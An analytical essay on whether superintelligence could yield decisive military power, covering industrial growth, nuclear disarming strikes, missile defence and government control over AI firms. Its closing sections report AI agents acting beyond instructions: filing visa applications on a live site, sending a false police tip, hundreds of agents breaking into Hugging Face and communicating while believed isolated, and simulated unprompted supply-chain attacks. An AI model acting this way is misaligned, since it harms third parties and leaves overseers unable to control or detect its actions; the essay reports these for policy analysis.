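A superintelligence might raise the production limit by designing and running robot factories, some of which would make more robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an "industrial explosion". In their example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are always doing so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years.

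That would transform an economy within a decade or two, but it might be too slow to win a short race. The number of factories would grow about 16-fold in ten years, but only 1.3- to 2.3-fold during the one- to three-year lead that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

The paper suggests growth could be much faster. Its example is a robot that costs $100,000 and works nearly round the clock, replacing about five people who each earn $50,000 a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months. If the number of robots doubled every six months, there would be 64 times as many after three years, and Weisiger's resupply limit would matter much less to the country that owned them.

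But a robot that pays for itself in six months can't necessarily build another robot in that time. The example also assumes that robots can do almost all skilled manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They expect growth to start fairly gradually, because people would have to build the first good robots. Growth would also need enough mines, electricity and chip factories, and officials willing to approve building sites quickly. Even then, a country would have to convert some of its factories to make explosives and rocket motors, which are dangerous to produce and need specialised plants.

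The country with the best AI might not gain the most from this. China already manufactures more than any other country, so it might win a contest that depended on factories even if it were behind in AI, as long as it was only a year or two behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that authoritarian countries could grow faster by reinvesting more of what they produce or ignoring environmental rules.

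### The Conquistadors and the Aztecs

Hendrycks and colleagues give no historical evidence for their comparison with the Conquistadors. Many readers will remember the comparison, but the history is less one-sided than it implies.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. They had steel swords, armour, guns and horses, none of which the Aztecs had. Those advantages were large but not enough by themselves. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed hundreds of them.

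Cortés took the city the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. The allies did much of the fighting, carried supplies and gave the Spaniards somewhere to recover after their defeat. Smallpox had meanwhile killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, while many of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children.

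The Aztecs also adapted, fixing captured Spanish swords to long poles for use against horses and driving stakes into the lake bed to trap Spanish boats. They had too little time, but the Mapuche, in what is now Chile, had longer. They learned to fight on horseback and kept much of their territory independent for about three centuries.

A defender of the comparison could point out that Europeans sometimes won without help from disease. In 1511, the Portuguese captured Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, with little more than a thousand soldiers. But they mostly held ports and sea routes and did not conquer the large inland states. That looks more like what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance than complete control.

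A state with superintelligence might reproduce some of Cortés's other advantages. It could offer technology or protection to countries that disliked its rival, and a very persuasive system might help it find allies among them. An engineered disease would be much less reliable than smallpox was for Cortés, because the attacker would first have to protect its own people.

The comparison fails most clearly on retaliation. The Aztecs had no way to attack Spain, but a nuclear-armed state losing to better weapons could still destroy the winner's cities, unless the winner had first found and disabled the loser's nuclear forces.

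## Disarming a nuclear rival

The strong reading of the claim, in which superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, depends mainly on whether a disarming first strike could work.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think a government-controlled superintelligence probably couldn't disarm a nuclear rival. In an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, they describe three ways to prevent retaliation: destroy the weapons, stop the launch order from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could combine these methods successfully by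 the mid-2030s.

### Why a lead is not enough

A state can use nuclear weapons on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon explains why he thinks people still underrate how much this changed war. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

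Winter-Levy's main example is North Korea. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic power and still can't make it give up much that it cares about. If AI made the American and South Korean economies ten times larger, the ratio would be 10,000 to one, but North Korea could still threaten to destroy Seoul.

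Deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with far better AI could win wars like that repeatedly. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A United States that lost the AI race might therefore lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance.

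### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. The United States has fourteen, according to the Hoover Institution. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, though most carry far fewer.

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

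AI might be good at finding a faint sound in noisy recordings. But Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that any detection method has to trade missed submarines against false alarms. Suppose a sensor network checks a million recordings an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000. It would produce 100 false alarms an hour, with perhaps ten real submarines in the whole ocean. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more submarines. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but only up to a point, because a recording may contain too little of the submarine's sound for any program to recover.

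Submarines also move, so one may slip into an area that the hunters have just searched. If the search is random, the usual formula for the chance of finding a given submarine is:

*chance of detection = 1 − exp(−c)*

Here *c* is the total area the hunters have covered, counting repeat visits, divided by the size of the region. Covering an area equal to the whole region gives a 63% chance of finding the submarine. Covering three times that area gives 95%, and no amount of searching gives 100%. An AI could plan a better search than a random one, but a submarine crew that hears the hunters can also do better than moving at random.

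Submarines leave other traces, including slight disturbances at the surface and in the Earth's magnetic field. Pimpale suggests searching for submarines with a large number of radar satellites, supplemented by lasers that can detect one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect surface effects in some conditions, but finds no evidence that it can reliably track submarines that stay deep and move slowly.

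The most recent peer-reviewed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), is also sceptical, judging a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. It finds that of the new technologies people worry about, only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. An earlier report, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), warned that hiding submarines might become impossibly difficult by the 2050s.

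Forecasts of this kind assume an ordinary pace of research. If a superintelligence made several decades of progress in a few years, "not for decades" would be much less reassuring. But the attacker would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, including in waters the other side patrols.

Cote (2019) stresses that how well a submarine can hide also depends on which country it belongs to and where it operates. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well because they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Russia and China now keep their missile submarines closer to home, in areas they can defend with aircraft, ships and mines. The United States had 96 attack submarines available to hunt missile submarines in 1985 but only 50 in 2022.

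Stefanick expects new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a network of sensors that China is already building from the seabed to space. The network could help China both find American submarines and protect its own.

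The defender can also use cheaper methods, such as playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or jamming the attacker's sensors. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where enemy navies can't follow.

### Finding mobile launchers and hitting silos

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews can hide the trucks under nets and bridges or in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can see through darkness and cloud, but they produce more images than analysts can study. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help most with analyzing these images. China shows off its launchers at parades in Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train the AI on.

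A launcher also rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) describes the guards and separate warhead crews that go with it. An enemy can track their vehicles and radio messages.

The attacker then has to hit the launcher before it moves far. If a launcher can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, after half an hour it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within four kilometres, it covers about 50 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least 56 warheads for that launcher. After five minutes, the area is 36 times smaller, and a handful of warheads would be enough. The delay includes the flight time of the attacker's missile, so quick detection is of limited use unless the attacker's weapons are fast or can change their aim in flight.

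The calculation overstates the area in which launchers can hide, because heavy launchers mostly have to stay on roads. But it shows why simple countermeasures can work, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples that area.

Decoys make the problem harder. If a country had 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, an AI that classified 95% of each correctly would identify 95 real launchers and 45 decoys as targets. The attacker would have to hit 140 targets instead of 1,000, but five real launchers would survive. The attacker could have the AI include more doubtful cases, but would then waste warheads on more decoys.

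Researchers who have closely studied satellites and mobile missiles tend to think the missiles can survive. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, finds that cheap or readily available countermeasures work against radar satellites. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) says other scholars underestimate how hard tracking is because they assume crews will operate their launchers badly.

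The attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by striking without warning in peacetime. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. Almost everything else is at a known, fixed location, so the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines.

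Missile silos are fixed targets, hardened to survive anything but a very close hit. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that accurate weapons have made hardening much less useful, and that better sensors have made hiding less useful. A country can still save its silo missiles by launching them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia take up to about 30 minutes to arrive. But Pimpale thinks missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

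This is the most worrying version of a disarming strike, and it doesn't depend on tracking every mobile missile launcher in Siberia. But if the defender had reason to fear an attack, it could use existing technology to undo much of the advantage within days, by sending more submarines to sea and dispersing its launchers. Keeping forces dispersed for years, however, would be expensive and would wear out crews and equipment.

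### Disabling nuclear command and control

An attacker that couldn't destroy every weapon might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. According to Lalwani, US nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit even if an attacker found them.

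Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help disarm a nuclear rival, and the hardest to assess. Models have already found flaws in sensitive government systems, but nuclear networks are probably among the best protected anywhere. A state that discovered an intruder in its own might also expect a nuclear attack.

A successful hack might only delay the victim's response, since the victim could repair its networks or switch to a backup while its submarines and missiles remained intact. Even a delay could be very useful to the attacker. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay fairly optimistic about what superintelligence could do, suggests disrupting a rival's decisions for minutes or hours while the attacker hunts down the remaining weapons.

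Governments have long prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a handwritten "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

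Nuclear weapons don't need sophisticated computers. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first atomic bombs had none, and that missiles can work with 1950s technology. Fearon thinks states could make their launch orders very hard to fake by combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. A superintelligence can't hack paper codes in a submarine's safe, though it might persuade or blackmail someone who can open the safe. Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but adds that by then nuclear weapons might not be among the world's top five problems.

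### Missile defence

If an attacker had a good missile defence, its first strike could miss a few of its rival's weapons. A missile is easiest to stop just after launch, while its engine is burning and it is slow and bright, but an interceptor has to be close enough to reach it in those few minutes. Once the engine stops, the warheads coast through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, perhaps among decoys that look the same to a sensor.

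Pimpale says the United States has only 44 interceptors for this coasting phase, each with a 55% chance of success. If these chances are independent, firing three interceptors at a warhead gives a 91% chance of stopping it. Doing this against 14 warheads would use 42 interceptors and give only about a 26% chance of stopping them all, and decoys would lower that chance further.

His solution is about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which could attack missiles soon after launch. At any moment, most of them would be over the wrong part of the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times more for a missile that finishes its burn sooner. At 1,600 per missile, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. If faster-burning missiles required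 three times as many interceptors, the system could stop about 20, slightly more than the 16 that a modern Russian missile submarine carries.

A constellation of this size might cope with the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not with a full Russian attack. The number of interceptors needed would fall if interceptors improved and rise if missiles did.

Missiles have always cost less than the defences against them. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could afford far more interceptors. His core argument is that every requirement for a disarming strike is physically possible, and that AI could make them all affordable for the country in the lead.

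However, Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, and the same essay forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. In the accounts he cites for the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, between 31% and 51% of spending goes on making products and providing launches. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing and left those costs alone, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. Pimpale expects savings in manufacturing too, because much of the work there is also done at a desk and suppliers' prices include their own engineers' wages, but those savings would have to be very large to achieve even a tenfold fall.

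A perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack a coastal city from thousands of miles away. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country and hide them there in advance. Smugglers already get large quantities of drugs across borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

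### The odds of destroying everything

As with the cyberattack on 50 networks, high odds against each target can mean poor odds of getting them all. Take a country with 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers in the field. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying everything is:

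*0.95^10 × 0.99^100 = 0.60 × 0.37 = 0.22*

So even an attacker this capable would fail to destroy all 110 targets nearly four times out of five. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each target. For a 99% chance, it would need about 99.99%.

This calculation depends heavily on whether each launcher's chance of being hit is independent of the others. The attacker might find all the submarines with the same method, which either works on all of them or fails on all of them. Or it might have only 99 weapons that can reach the 100 launchers in time. Each launcher would then still have a 99% chance of being hit, but one would always survive.

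| How the outcomes are related | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers | Chance of destroying everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 37% | 22% |
| All submarines share one fate, and so do all launchers | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| At most one submarine and one launcher ever survive | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The chance of success against each target is the same in every row, yet the chance of complete success ranges from zero to 94%. The middle row shows the best hope for an attacker with a superintelligence, because one scientific breakthrough might expose a whole fleet. But failure would also be much worse, because there would be a 5% chance that all ten submarines survived, with hundreds of warheads.

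Missile defence improves the attacker's odds, but how much depends on how many warheads survive the first strike. If ten survive and the attacker has a 90% chance of stopping each, it stops them all only 35% of the time. If one submarine survives with 64 warheads, the chance of stopping them all is about 0.1%.

Launchers are easier to deal with because each carries far fewer warheads. If each carries one, adding this defence raises the chance of escaping retaliation from 22% to about 54% in the independent case. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the submarines, so the attacker gains little from further improvements against launchers until it can find submarines more reliably.

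### An attack nobody can rehearse

These probabilities are invented, and Fearon's main objection is that a real attacker would have trouble finding better ones. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, software, missiles and people, and nobody could test them together. A strike happens only once, so the attacker couldn't find and fix problems through daily use, as engineers can with air traffic systems, which are also very complicated.

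The attacker would have to rely on simulations, as in a cyberattack. Fearon thinks it would be hard to tell whether a superintelligence's forecasts were better than human ones or just more misleading. He concludes that AGI is "not likely" to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike against a country that has arranged its forces well.

He also objects to arguments that allow the AI any capability the laws of physics permit, because they always end in the AI's favour and so don't help anyone decide what to do. For example, if the defender disconnects its command system from every network, someone can suppose that the AI brainwashes the operators, and if the defender smuggles in a bomb, someone can suppose that the AI catches every smuggler.

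Winter-Levy asks what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a general's private coin toss, as in the example of the two mountain passes. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may also be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. He relies more on the fact that the defender only has to create doubt, and can often do so with cheap nets and decoys.

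Fearon's case is strongest for countries with large and varied forces. A country with a few dozen warheads and no submarines has fewer ways to recover from a mistake, and it may not have the money or time to arrange its forces well. His coin toss also doesn't protect a submarine that the attacker can follow continuously.

Fearon considers wider access to weapons of mass destruction a larger danger than a disarming strike, because someone among eight billion people would want to release a plague. He also worries about propaganda that destroys trust and makes it harder for a society to act together. If he is right, a government's control over a superintelligence could be less dangerous than everyone else's access to weaker systems.

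### Could a lead be too fast for countermeasures?

Most of the sceptics' countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquires modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In reality, missiles improved gradually and both countries had time to hide and protect their forces. A superintelligence might produce several such advances before a rival could respond to the first.

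The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time to improve its own AI. It argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has a strong AI industry and could keep changing its defences. Russia has a huge arsenal but little AI, so it might slowly fall behind until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. Small nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm or pressure. These are one essay's guesses, but the distinction is sensible, because an AI lead that wouldn't work against China might be enough to disarm or pressure North Korea or Pakistan.

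Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously. They say the outcome would depend on whether the leader in AI turned its progress into military capability faster than its rivals adapted. If it did, there could be dangerous periods in which one side's forces were vulnerable. A sudden improvement in how an intelligence agency analyses the data it already has would be especially dangerous, because the rival might not notice.

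But an attacker can't hide 100,000 interceptors or an ocean full of drones nearly as easily. It could disguise orbital weapons as data centres, as Pimpale suggests, but a rival would still see the launches and might assume they carried weapons. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to achieve a disarming capability. Without superintelligence, China dug more than 300 new missile silos in a few years from about 2020.

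Pimpale replies that the leader would overcome each new defence faster and more cheaply than the rival could build it. That could be true of software and new designs, but it is less convincing for simple measures, such as dispersing trucks or putting another submarine to sea. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if the leader could find submarines using existing sensors, because then a software change might be enough. Nobody has publicly shown that those sensors collect the necessary information.

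### The dilemma if deterrence breaks

Goldstein and Salib argue that nobody should be reassured by the prospect of winning the AI race. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, they say, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI undermines deterrence, countries will take great risks to restore it, endangering everyone, including the winner.

A government that feared losing its leaders to an AI-directed attack could give more officers the authority to launch. It could also build a system that launches automatically unless it keeps receiving a coded signal. Either measure would make a disarming strike harder but could start a nuclear war by mistake. The country leading in AI would then face this added risk even before it could disarm its rival.

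They also suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating bombs in a remote part of its own territory, which missile defence couldn't prevent. This is less plausible, because explosions in a desert would probably produce far less soot than burning cities.

The argument is persuasive about the transition, but less so about what would follow. If one country disarmed all its rivals, nobody would have the weapons to threaten it. Goldstein and Salib accept that it could then demand tribute or annex territory. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it would give the winner a decisive advantage.

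### How sure would a leader have to be?

Lalwani asks whether the president would believe a claim that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with "100% certainty," and whether he would risk the country on it.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how sure he would have to be. Let *G* be how much better off the leader thinks the country would be after a successful strike than if it never attacked, and *L* how much worse off it would be after a failed one. The strike is worth attempting, on this narrow reckoning, only if the probability of success *p* satisfies:

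*p > L/(L + G)*

If failure would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, the probability of success, *p*, has to be above 99% for the strike to be worthwhile. If failure would be 1,000 times as bad, *p* has to be above 99.9%. This calculation leaves out the people the strike would kill in the other country and assumes the leader doesn't expect to be attacked first.

Showing that a system is this reliable takes many trials, and nobody can run even one trial of a complete disarming strike. To be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time, a government would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. For less than 0.1%, it would need about 3,000.

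The government could test parts of the plan. The AI could try to find the country's own submarines while their crews did everything possible to hide. It could also predict where foreign submarines were, and the navy could send a boat to check. A long record of correct predictions would be real evidence and the best reply to Fearon's point about testing. But it would show only that the AI could find submarines, not that the military could destroy them all at once. The enemy might also behave differently in a crisis.

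The hardest thing to check is whether the list is complete. One partial test is to run two separate searches and estimate the total from their overlap, as biologists do when they count wild animals. If one search finds 95 launchers, the other finds 90 and 86 appear on both lists, the searches have found 99 between them. The estimated total is also about 99 (95 × 90/86), which suggests that none are missing. This method assumes that finding a launcher in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other, but a launcher that has spent two years in a tunnel could easily be missing from both lists.

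Not all leaders would need an attack to destroy every enemy weapon. Some American strategists favour "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible even if some will survive, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy says this approach has long been US policy, while most academics think even a few surviving weapons would make the attack pointless. In the example above that assumes independence, though, there is a 40% chance that at least one submarine survives, and a submarine with 64 warheads could destroy far more than two cities.

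A leader might also trust the AI too much. Horowitz argues that people tend to overestimate a new technology early on, and then stop looking for its mistakes. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was wrong. A president whose AI had been right about everything for three years might find it much harder to reject such a warning.

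The leader might hope to get its way without attacking, by convincing the rival that it could be disarmed. The most convincing proof would be the exact locations of all the rival's submarines. But revealing them would show the rival that its hiding methods had failed, and it could start changing them the same day.

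## Whether a government could direct and stop the system

A leader who ordered a disarming strike on a superintelligence's advice would need the advice to be right, the system to follow instructions, and his government to be in control of it. In 2026, the US government showed that it could get a leading model switched off, but it hasn't shown that it could run one. The companies that run these models have had trouble keeping them within their instructions.

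### Who holds the leading systems

Private companies own all the leading American models. The newest in November 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*. The US government is a customer for such models and sometimes tests them. Even if a company's engineers work inside an agency, as Anthropic's reportedly do at the NSA, the company still trains the model and employs most of the people who understand it.

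No federal law regulates AI models (NDTV, 2026). California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but a duty to report doesn't let officials tell a company what its model should do. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

Washington has instead stretched powers it had for other purposes. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control, which normally keeps goods and technical secrets out of foreign hands. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so everyone lost access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends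 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Accounts differ on what prompted the order. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) traces it to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a finding Amazon's chief executive passed on to officials. Anthropic replied that models already on the market had the same weakness. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. The department hadn't published its letter, so outsiders couldn't check these accounts.

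The legal basis is also questionable, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had long told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

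The order ended before any court had to rule on it. On 26 June, the department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No statute requires such approval, but a company whose best product has just been off the market for 18 days has good reason to seek it next time. Mondaq reports that another developer had already agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models first to a small group of partners.

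Washington has other ways to pressure a company. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company with that label can lose defence business. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put government orders first, though it is unclear whether he could use it to make a company train a model to his specifications.

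The government can probably stop a company from offering a model within a day, even if its authority to do so is doubtful. Directing a model is much harder. The June letter gave officials neither a copy of the weights nor anyone to run them, and for two weeks it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the company's model. A government that wanted to take over an AI project would need those researchers.

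### Voluntary arrangements

Most of the government's other arrangements depend on companies' agreement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to work with the government before releasing a new model. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests only what companies choose to give it.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

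Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported five days later that Clayton would lead the new Super Intelligence Force. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that anyone has built a superintelligence. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that its leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" of incidents but discussed no new laws at that meeting. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes considering whether to legally require companies to notify the government of breaches.

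The accord has gained deadlines since October. Officials met the six companies on 3 December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Novak writes in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the Justice Department also set up its own task force in November, mainly to protect American AI from theft and misuse.

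The larger change may come from Congress, where Democrats won both houses in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but could not easily get the 67 needed to override a veto. He thinks both parties might support compulsory incident reports and "kill switches" for shutting a system down in an emergency. These measures would strengthen the government's power to stop a system but would do little to help it direct one.

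### China's position

China's government has more formal power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their models. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese ministry that demanded a company's best model would probably meet less resistance than an American department would.

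China may not want to make such a demand yet, since Rendall and colleagues judge that it doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and a state can't recall a file that people worldwide have downloaded. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, carries a headline saying that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed AI needs safety measures.

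China might also steal American models. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights and so has fuller access to the leading models than the US government does. He gives no evidence for this, but the worry is reasonable. Clayton, in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, cites the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though he doesn't say that a state was behind it. If theft is that easy, a government that took over a superintelligence might not be the only one to have it for long.

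### When AI agents exceeded their instructions

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on "control incidents", an official term for AI disobedience. In a control incident, an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that breaks the limits its operator set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the term excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent.

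| Case | What AI agents did without instruction | When people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Visa forms, May and August 2026 | A model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete applications on a live State Department site | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Another Anthropic test sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in October |
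| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the company | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |

The State Department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The Hugging Face break-in was much more serious. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact while OpenAI thought they were isolated. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents had probably done it, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly.

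The UK's AI Security Institute has measured in simulation how often AI models attack targets outside their task without being asked. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, through software the targets relied on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives 6.3% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but it isn't necessarily four times as inclined to exceed its instructions. The institute counted completed attacks, so a weaker model's failed attempts would not show up in its rate.

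OpenAI had trouble with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, too. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved its public release, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The company presumably thinks the newer model is safe enough to release, but that doesn't mean the model always stays within its instructions.

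### What the incidents show about a superintelligence

These cases show that instructions and confinement don't always control a capable system, and that its owner may be slow to notice when they fail. If a government's agent had done to a foreign defence ministry what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, the government might have learned of it only when it was accused.

But none of these systems is known to have refused to be switched off or to have turned against its developer. METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, and the visa model was trying to finish a form. They pursued roughly the goals people had set, but by means nobody had authorised. People could still stop them, and in August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks. Most of the cases come from tests, some of which remove safeguards or push models in ways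 ordinary users don't.

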